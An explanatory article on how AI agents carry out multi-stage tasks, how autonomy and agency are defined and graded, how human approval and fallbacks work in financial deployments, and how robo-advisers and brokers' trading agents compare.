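# AI agents that complete multi-stage tasks without human intervention: what distinguishes them and how they are evaluated

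## What is an AI agent, and how does it carry out a task in several stages?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, taking it through other software and observing the result. Most current agents are built around a large language model, as chatbots are, but the software around the model is different. A chatbot can tell a shopper how to cancel an order, while an agent with access to the shop's systems can find the order, cancel it and refund the money. Similarly, an investment agent can place trades as well as describe a sensible portfolio. CFA Institute's *Agentic AI For Finance*, a guide from a professional body for investment managers and analysts, gives the example of a tool that brings a portfolio back to its target weights through a broker.

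By the end of 2026, agents can do a good deal of the work that people do on a computer. They write and repair software, search the web, operate browsers, query databases and handle payments. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) catalogues 536 tools that agents can reach through 20 servers, all using one common standard for connecting models to other software. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls to answer a single request, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* mentions several companies that charge only for the customer support cases their agents resolve.

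### From language model to agent

A large language model takes text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A small program called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats for the next token.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case. The text so far is "refund order please", and the model has only four possible continuations, each of them the name of an action. If $z_i$ is the score of continuation $i$, its probability is

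$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. At $T = 1$, a score of 2.5 gives "look up the order" a probability of 64%. "Escalate the case" scores 1.35 and gets 20%, "ask for clarification" scores 1.0 and gets 14%, and "deny the request" scores −1.0 and gets 2%. (A real model would spell out each action over several tokens, with the same arithmetic at each one.)

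The model produces only text, so if it writes "cancel order", no order is cancelled unless other software acts on those words. That software is called the scaffold, or harness. It gives the model its tools, keeps the records and runs the loop of actions.

Bolin describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents follow much the same pattern. The scaffold first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of tools with the inputs each one needs, a description of what the agent may do without asking, some facts about the computer, and the user's request. It then sends the prompt to the model. If the model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and its inputs, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the request and the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies with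 a plain message to the user. Developers often add another stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

The agent's plans are part of this same text. The model may write out some reasoning before a tool call, and Codex also has a tool just for updating a list of planned steps. The plan and everything else the agent has found out affect later actions because they are included in the next prompt. Codex sends the full history with each request, so the history serves as a memory. Every model has a context window, a limit on how many tokens it can handle at once. When the history gets too long, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version, and any detail left out may be missing from every step that follows.

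One attempt by an agent at one task is a run. The full sequence of actions and observations in it is the trajectory.

### One run, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated shop with 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which change the shop's records. The shop's written policy allows a cancellation only while an order is pending. The customer must first confirm the order number and the reason, a rule that also appears in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a later test with the same kind of shop. The invented run below follows those rules but adds a separate refund tool to make the stages easier to see. A customer writes that she has ordered the same lamp twice and wants to cancel the second order and get her $40 back.

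| Step | Action | Result | Change in the outside world | Way to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the customer by email address | Her customer number | None | Not needed |
| 2 | Read her recent orders | Two pending orders for the same lamp, four minutes apart | None | Not needed |
| 3 | Ask her to confirm the order number and the reason | She confirms both | She has read a message | None |
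| 4 | Cancel the second order | Status: cancelled | The lamp will not ship | Place a new order |
| 5 | Refund $40 to her card | Error: payment not found | None | Not needed |
| 6 | Read her saved payment methods | The card's identifier, one digit different from the one in step 5 | None | Not needed |
| 7 | Refund $40 to the right card | Refund accepted | Money moves | Charge her again, if she agrees |
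| 8 | Read the order again | Cancelled, $40 refunded | None | Not needed |
| 9 | Tell her that the job is done | No tool call, so the loop stops | She has read a second message | None |

The agent recovers in steps 5 to 7 without a special repair mechanism. "Payment not found" is a τ-bench error message that the software returns when a payment identifier does not match the customer's profile. The scaffold adds the error to the record like any other result, and checking the identifier becomes a likely next action once the error is in the prompt. The error also means that no money has moved. If the refund request had timed out instead, the money might or might not have been sent, and a simple retry could have paid the customer twice. The agent would have needed to do the check in step 8 before trying again.

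*Revisable by Design (2026)* separates what an agent has learned from what it has changed. A developer can wipe the record and start the run afresh, but the order stays cancelled and the $40 stays in the customer's account. Waghmare and Sufi grade actions more finely, in five classes:

- no effect;
- restorable, where the agent can put back exactly what was there before;
- compensable, where a further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known cost;
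- hard to recover, where repair needs a person or an outside process;
- irreversible.

On these definitions, the cancellation looks compensable, provided the lamp is still in stock at the same price. The refund is probably hard to recover, since getting the money back depends on someone else. The two messages count as irreversible because nobody can unread them, though they are the least harmful changes in the table. Waghmare and Sufi stress that reversibility and severity are separate.

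An undo command does not settle the question either. They argue that an agent can restore the earlier state exactly only if it has a full record of that state and the authority to write it back without help, and if no outsider has seen or acted on the change in the meantime. Even then, the repair can cause new damage. In one experiment, they edited a file as an agent would, let a second writer change a different paragraph, and then restored the saved copy. This erased the second writer's work in all four variants of the test. A procedure that merged the two sets of changes kept it.

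The catalogue's grades are still rough. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft grades with AI assistance, 75 matched, and Sufi rated 67 of the other 73 as more serious than the draft had. *Always-On Agents (2026)*, a survey of agents that keep running and remembering over long periods, found that the ability to reverse outside effects such as payments is the rarest kind of rollback.

### How an early mistake travels

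A task has several stages when later actions use the results of earlier ones. A list of nine unrelated questions is therefore nine separate tasks. The lamp example is one task because step 4 uses the order number from step 2, and step 7 uses the price from step 2.

Suppose the customer had three lamp orders: the one she wanted, the accidental duplicate, and a third going to her sister. The agent mistakes the sister's order for the duplicate, and the customer confirms the order number without checking it. The shop cancels that order and refunds the $40, so her sister gets no lamp. No tool returns an error, and the check in step 8 shows a cancelled order with $40 refunded, as expected.

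The shop's software caught the mistyped card identifier at once because it compares identifiers with the customer's profile, but nothing checks whether an order matches what the customer meant. Yao and colleagues deliberately designed their test so that the tools check some rules, while others exist only in the written policy. In their simulated airline, for instance, baggage allowances depend on membership status and cabin class, but the agent itself must enter how many bags the passenger has to pay for. Anthropic warns that agents' errors can compound and advises developers to make sure each step returns real evidence from the environment. This is good advice, but it only helps with mistakes that such evidence can reveal.

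### Why two runs of the same task differ

The same agent can take different actions on the same request, and the most obvious cause is sampling. In the toy refund case, a decoder that samples according to the probabilities will start by looking up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and by escalating the case in about 20. The temperature controls how widely the probability is spread across the actions. At 0.5 the probability of the lookup rises to 87%, and at 2 it falls to 45%. A different draw in a chatbot often changes only the wording, but in an agent it can lead to a different tool call, whose result then stays in the prompt for every later step.

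Developers can set the temperature to zero so that the decoder always takes the most likely token. This stops the random draws but leaves some variation. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. One user's scores may therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is.

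Such differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) describe one run that gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run on the same question gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For the worst affected model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

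More precise arithmetic removes most of this variation, but it is slower or uses more memory. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, have since made the largest part of the calculation agree to the last bit on three generations of Nvidia processors, although some other parts of the model still lack that guarantee. They also found another source of variation in one model's standard prompt, which included the current date, so a test that ran past midnight no longer repeated the same task.

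In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how randomness affects agents by collecting 60,000 runs on 500 real software repairs. They used three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and repeated each combination ten times. Runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. In one pair at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and fixed the fault.

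A single pair cannot prove that the wording caused the failure. The repeats are firmer evidence, since the highest and lowest of ten success rates for the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread.

Outside a test, the agent's surroundings also change. For example, a lamp goes out of stock, a price changes, or a database responds slowly. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a fixed random seed makes the decoder's draws repeatable but cannot keep a web page or a database row from changing.

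### What a test of an agent is a test of

Bjarnason and colleagues define an agent as a pair, one model with one scaffold, and their results show why. Devstral-2, an open model made for coding, solved 63.5% of the 500 repairs in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other, at the same temperature. That gap of nearly 29 points is far larger than anything that chance produced between runs. The better result came from the scaffold that the researchers had deliberately kept minimal. (Devstral-2 is well behind the strongest models of late 2026, but the comparison concerns the scaffolds.)

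Tools can matter as much. While building a coding agent, Anthropic's engineers found that the model made mistakes with file locations given relative to the current folder after the agent had moved to a different one. They kept the same model but changed the tool to accept only full locations, and the mistakes stopped. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, treat the prompt format, the model's settings and the environment it runs in as part of what a test measures. They add that a failure may come from an ambiguous task or a broken scaffold rather than a lack of ability in the model.

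Permissions also belong on the list, because they determine how much damage a bad run can do. In Codex, the restrictions on file and network access cover only the built-in tool for running commands. Tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits, so adding one can increase the possible damage even if the model stays the same. CFA Institute gives two financial examples of limits outside the model: a check that blocks any trade larger than 5% of the portfolio, and a rule that a trader must approve each order before it goes to the market. An agent might propose the same mistaken trade with or without these limits, but the trade would go through only if they were absent. A test score therefore applies only to one combination of model, scaffold, tools and permissions, and a developer who changes any of them has a different agent to test.

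## What distinguishes an agent that works alone from a chatbot, a fixed program or a supervised assistant?

The customer-service agent in the lamp example could become a chatbot, a fixed program or a supervised assistant without any change to its model. If a developer removed its tools, it would be a chatbot. If the developer wrote out every step in advance and left the model to fill in the details, it would be close to a fixed program. If an employee checked the cancellation and the refund before they went through, it would be a supervised assistant.

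Researchers have argued since the 1990s about which of these differences makes something an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that the term still has no standard definition and that even leading AI companies stress different properties. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process.

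### Attempts at a definition

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser pointed out in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996) that this definition includes every program, if reading input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. They proposed a narrower definition, in which an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and acts in ways that affect what it senses later.

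A payroll program fails this test because its output does not normally change what it reads next, and because it runs once and then stops until someone starts it again. A thermostat passes because it turns on the heating and then measures a warmer room. Franklin and Graesser accepted that result and admitted that their class of agents was too large to be useful without further conditions. A spell checker that a writer runs on a finished document is usually not an agent, but one that corrects text as the writer types might be.

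The test also distinguishes agents from chatbots fairly well. Franklin and Graesser say that an agent doesn't need anyone else to supply its input or to interpret and use its output. An ordinary chatbot needs a person for both, while the lamp agent gets most of its input by calling tools, and the shop's software acts directly on its output.

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, worried that "agent" might become a "noise" term. Their "weak" notion requires an agent to run without direct intervention and have some control over its own actions, communicate with other agents or people, respond in time to changes around it, and take the initiative in pursuing goals. A thermostat probably doesn't qualify, because it only reacts and doesn't communicate with other agents or people.

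Wooldridge and Jennings also describe a stronger notion, in which an agent is a system that people describe or build in mental terms such as belief and intention. Such terms can be applied to almost anything. They borrow the example of a light switch, which could coherently be described as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes someone wants it to. The description is pointless because everyone already understands switches. They conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description needs mental terms. That may be reasonable philosophy, but it is an awkward test for a bank or a regulator, because an automated trader might stop counting as an agent once somebody understood its code, even though it would still have access to the market.

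More recent work mostly asks how much agency a system has. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, deliberately avoid a yes-or-no definition and list four characteristics that increase agency, especially in combination:

- underspecification, or how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it;
- directness of impact, or how far its actions affect the world with no person in between;
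- goal-directedness, or how far it behaves as if built to achieve a measurable objective;
- long-term planning, or how far its decisions depend on one another or look a long way ahead.

Chan and colleagues compare two ways of compiling a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers and writes the text, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic. They also say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but "do not have agency", because the robots affect only the product in front of them. Such a categorical claim is surprising, since their scheme has no cut-off for agency.

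In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that OpenAI published in 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues also treat agency as a matter of degree. Their components are the complexity of the goal, the complexity of the environment, adaptability to unexpected events, and independent execution, which is how reliably the system reaches its goals with little human intervention. Because independent execution depends on reliability, an incompetent system with permission to trade would rate low on it but high on Chan and colleagues' directness of impact, which is the more useful rating for anticipating harm.

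Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions and propose four dimensions, each with grades from 0 to 5. Efficacy is their term for the power to affect an environment, and generality is the range of tasks a system can handle. They grade four systems, all of them old by now:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
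|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

No single ranking would capture this, because ChatGPT-3.5 is more general than the car but has far less power to act. One weak spot is that efficacy depends partly on whether the environment is simulated, physical, or one that the system can affect only through people. A $40 refund or a sale of shares fits none of these categories well, since it involves no physical object and nobody has to carry it out for the agent.

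### Five features, each with degrees

Five features recur in these accounts, although few definitions contain all of them. The examples below are invented.

| Feature | A little of it | A lot of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of a goal | Answer one question about a fund | Keep a portfolio close to its target weights for years |
| Choice of steps | Fill in the text of a step that a developer has fixed | Decide which data to read and which trades to make |
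| Power to act | Suggest a trade | Send orders to the broker |
| Adaptation to results | Report that an order failed | Find out why it failed and change the plan |
| Independence from approval | Wait for a person to accept each order | Trade first and notify a person afterwards |

Some authors add memory. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, links memory to "temporal coherence", which means staying consistent across memory, context and intent. Temporal coherence is also one of Lassiter and Bent's five dimensions.

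Agents differ from chatbots mainly in their ability to act. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) notes that chatbots often cause harm through people who act on their output, for example by running malicious code, while agents can cause harm directly.

The word "autonomy" is confusing because it covers two of the rows. For Russell and Norvig, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of what it perceives and learns. In most recent literature, the word means independence from a supervisor. A system can have a lot of one kind of autonomy and little of the other.

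### Workflows and agents

Anthropic classifies a system as a workflow if the developer's code determines the order of model and tool calls, and as an agent if the model directs the process and decides which tools to use.

CFA Institute describes a workflow for drafting a credit memo, a report on whether a company is likely to repay its debts. The workflow retrieves the latest financial statements, summarises the key figures, generates a table of risks and assembles the memo, always in that order. A workflow can also branch. One research-assistant workflow uses a model to classify each query as being about shares, credit or the wider economy, then follows the matching procedure. The model chooses which procedure to follow, but a developer wrote all three.

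The difference shows up when something unexpected happens. When the lamp refund failed, a workflow would have followed its developer's plan for that case, perhaps passing it to an employee. The agent checked the saved cards, though nobody had written that step for it. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later guide, describes this as adapting to feedback and intermediate results.

Not everyone uses this boundary. According to CFA Institute, OpenAI clearly excludes only systems that make a single call to a model, such as simple chatbots, so its definition would not rule out the credit memo system. CFA Institute follows Anthropic's definition and expects finance firms to prefer workflows because workflows offer more control and predictability.

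Whether a system follows fixed steps has little to do with whether a person supervises it. A fixed workflow can run unsupervised every night, and an agent that chooses all its own steps can still ask permission for each one.

### A kind of system or a matter of degree?

The main argument for treating agents as a distinct kind is that if every program is an agent, calling something an agent conveys nothing. Franklin and Graesser wanted a basic definition to which researchers could add conditions to name clear subclasses, such as agents that learn or agents that move between computers. Lassiter and Bent point to a practical problem with not having a definition. Researchers use the same word for a system that calls a tool, one that pursues a goal over many steps and one that changes its behaviour over time, although each needs different tests.

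By contrast, Shavit and colleagues argue that there is no clear line between "agents" and systems such as GPT-4. Any cut-off would put similar systems in different categories. A workflow with 50 branches may behave more flexibly than an agent with two tools, and the risks of either depend on how it can affect the world. Even Franklin and Graesser expected their definition to fail in borderline cases.

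Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's position is a workable compromise. They hold that something is not an agent if it pursues no goal or cannot influence its environment, and that everything above that minimum comes in grades. For testing, the grades matter more than the label, because a tester cannot tell from the label alone which tools to watch or how much damage to expect. Anthropic's boundary is still worth keeping because a tester can list the paths through a workflow and try each one, but nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might choose.

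### Scales of autonomy

Scales that measure how independently a machine works from its supervisor are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea machines remotely. The best-known scale derived from it is the levels of automation for self-driving cars.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the role left to the user. For each level, they imagine asking the same agent, with the same model and tools, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

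1. As an operator, the user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries and summarises reports on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan, shares out the work and can take over at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user answers questions about what to explore, and can pause the agent or ask for changes. The agent leads the work.
4. As an approver, the user supplies passwords and signs off on important choices that the agent has already made, such as the format of the report.
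5. As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from ability. They also distinguish it from agency, the capacity to act on an intention. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision has little agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has high agency but little autonomy.

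Their proposed measurement fits this idea less well because it comes closer to measuring ability. A tester would first run the agent alone, then allow approvals, then give more help, until the agent reached a chosen success rate. The result would show how much help the agent needs, but a developer may require an agent to get approval even when it could easily finish alone.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes five tiers for banks and other financial firms. Each tier specifies what the agent does and who or what takes over when it cannot continue.

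| Tier | What the agent does | Fallback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests; a person does the work | None needed, as the person is already in charge | Summarises an earnings call for an analyst |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each at a person's request | The person, throughout | Drafts one client email, which a manager edits and sends |
| T2 | Carries out several steps; a person approves every material action and sees what it will affect | The person, throughout | Prepares a loan application, pausing before each change to the records |
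| T3 | Handles the whole task within limits; asks for help when unsure or when it meets a listed hazard | A person, after the agent asks | Closes low-scoring alerts about suspicious trades and escalates the rest |
| T4 | Acts within limits without approval at the time; software blocks everything else | The system, by moving to a tested safe state and notifying a person afterwards | Approves or declines card payments in milliseconds |

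If nobody has specified the limits or the fallback, Hsu and colleagues give the deployment a U, for "unprofiled", and treat this as a problem to fix.

The levels of the two scales do not match exactly. Feng and colleagues' approver deals only with obstacles and consequential actions, so that level is closer to T3 than to T2. Their observer level, like T4, has no approvals, but it does not require T4's software limits and tested safe state. A system at a high tier can also have little agency. The card-payment system at T4 makes one quick decision at a time and would hardly count as an agent by Anthropic's definition. An agent that works alone must both choose its own steps and act without approval.

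### One task at T1, T2 and T4

Suppose a client with $100,000 wants 60% in a stock fund and 40% in a bond fund. Share prices have risen, so the client now holds $64,000 in stocks and $36,000 in bonds. Getting back to the target means selling $4,000 of the stock fund and putting the money in the bond fund.

At T1, the software never moves from one step to the next by itself. A human adviser asks it for the current weights, then asks it to calculate the trade and, after that, to draft the order. The adviser checks the draft and sends it.

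At T2, the adviser asks once. The agent reads the account, calculates the trades and prepares both orders. Before placing each order, it stops and shows the fund, the amount and the client's name, and the adviser approves, edits or rejects the order.

At T4, the agent checks the account every morning and trades when the weights have drifted too far. It can trade only these two funds, and the software blocks any order above 5% of the portfolio, the limit that CFA Institute uses as an example. The adviser reads about the trades later.

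Suppose the price feed shows the stock fund at half its true price. The account appears to hold $32,000 in stocks and $36,000 in bonds, so the calculated trade is to buy $8,800 of stocks. That would actually take the client to almost 73% stocks. At T1 the adviser has several chances to notice the error, starting with the strange weights. At T2 the adviser has one main chance, when the order appears on the screen. At T4 the 5% limit blocks the order, and in a well-designed system the agent then stops trading and alerts the adviser.

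If the price were only 10% too low, the agent would sell $1,440 of stocks instead of $4,000, and the limit would not stop the order. An attentive adviser at T2 might catch the error, but only by checking the price as well as the order.

### When approval is only a formality

The same model could power all three versions, so Hsu and colleagues assign the tier to a deployment. A vendor can describe what its product can do, but the firm that installs it decides on the tools, credentials and approvals.

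The tier also depends on how reviewers behave, not just on the settings. Hsu and colleagues classify a deployment as T2 only if the approval log shows that people take time over proposals and sometimes edit or reject them. If reviewers consistently accept everything by reflex, the deployment counts as T3, even though the software still requests permission at every step. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that can earn money once a user clicks "approve" carries much the same risks as one that needs no click.

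Such a deployment may not even qualify as T3. T3's fallback is a person who responds when the agent asks for help, and someone who approves everything will probably approve that request too. The deployment may also lack the software blocks and safe state that T4 requires, which would leave it with no working fallback.

People who watch a competent system tend to become slow, disengaged and prone to approving by reflex, according to research summarised by Hsu and colleagues. That research includes Bainbridge's analysis of the supervisor's role, experiments on complacency, and the record of drivers asked to take over from automated cars. Shavit and colleagues add that a person who must approve many decisions has less time for each, and may lack the context to understand what an action will do.

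Evidence from AI agents is thinner. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic had an interest in this finding because it was explaining why it had made a mode with fewer interruptions the default. It also says that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands.

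An approval rate doesn't show whether a reviewer is paying attention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are harmful. A reviewer who rejects exactly those 30 has the same 97% approval rate as one who rejects 30 at random, but the second reviewer catches only about one harmful request on average.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more. They seem to have moved from checking each action to supervising the whole run. That could be sensible when the agent is editing code that is easy to restore, but an interruption may come too late to stop a payment.

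Hsu and colleagues propose a more direct check, in which the firm occasionally plants a materially wrong proposal and, if the reviewer approves it, blocks it before it takes effect. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of planted errors they reject. In the example above, the perfect reviewer would have a catch rate of 100% and the careless one about 3%, even though their approval rates are identical.

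The planted errors have to resemble real ones. A reviewer might catch every order for the wrong client and still miss the $8,800 stock purchase, because the approval screen looks normal to anyone who doesn't know the price. If reviewers miss such errors, the firm can show them more context, require a closer review when particular hazards arise, or stop relying on human review. Hsu and colleagues argue that a well-built T4 deployment with a tested safe state may be safer than a T3 deployment whose human fallback is unreliable.

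## How does a robo-adviser work, and is it an agent?

A robo-adviser is an online service that builds an investment portfolio from a client's answers to questions and manages it with little or no human involvement. Firms such as Betterment and Wealthfront launched the first commercial ones in the United States between about 2008 and 2012, according to *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026). They offered cheap, diversified portfolios to people with small balances or no human adviser. By March 2022, Betterment reported managing $33.8 billion.

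### From questionnaire to portfolio

Most services follow much the same sequence, which Gamba and colleagues describe along with Feng, Li and Liu (2025), in *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation*.

| Stage | What it settles | Typical rule | People involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The client's finances, goals, time horizon and attitude to risk | The same fixed questions for everyone | The client answers |
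| Risk score | The client's risk category | Points for each answer, with cut-offs | None |
| Choice of portfolio | The share of money in each fund | One model portfolio per category | The client accepts it or changes it |
| Orders | How much of each fund to buy | Deposit multiplied by target share | None |
| Monitoring | Whether the account needs a trade | Regular comparison with the targets | None |
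| Rebalancing | What to sell and what to buy | Return to target after enough drift | None |
| Tax-loss harvesting | Which losing holdings to sell and replace | A large enough loss and an approved substitute | The client may have to switch it on once |

Suppose a client with $10,000 scores 14 out of 25 on a robo-adviser's questionnaire. The service classes anyone who scores 12 to 16 as "moderate" and recommends putting 60% of their money in a stock fund and 40% in a bond fund. The client accepts this and gives the firm discretion, meaning that it can trade in her account without asking each time. The firm's employees had already written the questions, set the cut-offs and picked the funds, and the software applies their choices to every client.

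In principle, the share in stocks comes from portfolio theory. The textbook rule for dividing money between stocks and a safe asset is

$$w = \frac{\mu - r}{\gamma\sigma^2}$$

Here $w$ is the share in stocks, $\mu - r$ is their expected excess return over the safe asset, $\sigma^2$ is their variance (the square of their volatility), and $\gamma$ measures the client's risk aversion. The rule assumes that the client values a portfolio at its expected excess return minus a penalty for risk, $w(\mu - r) - \frac{1}{2}\gamma w^2\sigma^2$. Because the penalty grows with the square of $w$, there is a point beyond which each extra dollar in stocks raises the penalty by more than it raises the expected return, and the formula gives the share at that point.

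With an excess return of 5% and volatility of 18%, the rule puts about 51% in stocks at a risk aversion of 3 and 31% at 5. At a risk aversion of 3, the penalty for holding only stocks is about 4.9% a year, which cancels nearly all of the 5% excess return. The invented client's 60% in stocks corresponds to a risk aversion of about 2.6.

Nobody can observe that number directly. A questionnaire might ask how she would react if her savings fell by a fifth, and the firm then converts her answer into a level of risk aversion or, more simply, a category. The expected return is also a guess. With risk aversion at 3, lowering that guess from 5% to 4% cuts the stock share from 51% to 41%, which is half the effect of raising risk aversion to 5.

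Two firms could therefore assess a client the same way and still give her different portfolios. Gamba and colleagues report that audits from about 2018 to 2020 found this, and that the differences were too large for portfolio theory to explain. Some questions had no visible effect on the client's risk category. Defaults had a large effect. In one study, investors who had previously held only stocks kept the platform's default of 50% stocks.

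### Keeping the portfolio on target

Suppose the client's stocks rise by 20% while her bonds stay flat. Her $6,000 in stocks becomes $7,200, the portfolio is worth $11,200, and stocks make up 64.3% of it. To return stocks to 60%, or $6,720, the service sells $480 of the stock fund and buys bonds with the money.

A service that waits for a drift of five percentage points would not trade here until stocks had risen by almost 24%. If the client deposited $800, the service could put all of it in bonds and get back to 60% stocks without selling anything, which would also avoid tax on the $80 of profit in the $480 sale. The developers have to make these choices in advance.

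Tax-loss harvesting is harder to get right. An investor who sells a fund for less than she paid can set the loss against taxable gains elsewhere. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment advisers, described Betterment's version in *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023). The software scans taxable accounts for losses, sells a fund that meets certain conditions, and buys a closely correlated one so that the client keeps a similar mix of investments. If a fund that cost $5,000 is now worth $4,400, the sale produces a $600 loss, which saves $90 at a tax rate of 15%. (Some of this may only be a delay, because the replacement has a lower purchase price and could produce a bigger taxable gain later.)

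The US wash-sale rule complicates harvesting. If the client buys the same or a substantially identical fund within 30 days of the sale, she can't use the loss that year. A rebalancing trade three weeks later could cancel the benefit by buying back the original fund, and so could a purchase the client requests herself. The harvesting code therefore has to account for any trade the rest of the service might make.

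### Is it an agent?

By the five features of agency, a robo-adviser is an agent in some respects but not others. The table compares it with two kinds of AI adviser, which are large language models that people use for investment advice.

| Feature | Conventional robo-adviser | AI adviser that only talks | AI adviser that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of a goal | Keeps a portfolio near its targets for years | Answers questions, usually within one conversation | Pursues the goal that the client sets |
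| Choice of steps | Almost none | Chooses what to ask and look up | Also chooses which trades to make |
| Power to act | Trades in the account | None, unless the client follows the advice | Trades, within the broker's limits |
| Adaptation to results | Uses fallbacks that developers wrote | Revises its advice when it learns something new | Can also change its plan after a failed order |
| Independence from approval | Trades without asking | The client makes every decision | Depends on the settings |

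A conventional robo-adviser passes Franklin and Graesser's test for an agent, much as their thermostat does, because each trade changes the portfolio weights that the software reads next. Under Anthropic's stricter definition, it is a workflow rather than an agent, even though it works alone, because developers fixed its steps in code. Betterment's harvesting software, for instance, had a ranked list of up to three funds for each eligible type of asset. It could switch between them, but the firm's employees had to find a fourth.

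Unlike a robo-adviser, an AI adviser that only talks can adapt its advice to what a client says, but it can't trade for her. Suppose she mentions that she may lose her job in March. The robo-adviser can't use this unless its questionnaire covers job security and she goes back to change her answers. The AI adviser can ask about her savings and suggest moving $3,000 into cash, but she has to place the order. An AI adviser with access to her account could sell the funds that evening. If it had misunderstood her, she might find out only after the sale.

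### What brokers allowed by late 2026

Several US brokers began letting AI trade for ordinary clients during 2026. In March, Public launched agents that monitor markets, move money and trade on a client's instructions. According to the firm's announcement in FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios*, they execute a task exactly as the client defines it and make no independent decisions. If so, although Public calls them agents, they are closer to a robo-adviser whose rules the client writes in plain English.

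In June, Interactive Brokers (2026) connected client accounts to Anthropic's Claude and stressed that the client would approve every trade. Finance Magnates' *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude* explained that the AI's instructions went to a separate tab and became orders only if the client submitted them. In October, Interactive Brokers (2026) announced that eligible clients could authorise a connected AI to submit trades on criteria the clients define, across more than 75,000 stocks, options and funds. Bulusu's (2026) *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface* confirms that these clients need not approve each trade.

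In the largest rollout, Robinhood began offering all of its roughly 29 million customers trading agents that run on OpenAI or Anthropic models, as Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. The rollout began in late September. The agent trades from a dedicated account, and the customer can limit how much it trades at a time. Customers had already opened more than 150,000 accounts for an earlier version that let technical users connect their own agents.

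Roberts says users can opt for Robinhood's approval step, while Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* describes approvals as "turned on by default". Either way, customers don't have to use them. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that an outside agent connected by a customer can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to. Such an agent can also read the balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can trade in only one.

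If approvals are on and customers actually review the trades, the agent looks like T2 on Hsu and colleagues' scale. With approvals off, it would be T4 only if software enforced its limits and it had a tested safe state to fall back on. A spending cap meets part of that requirement.

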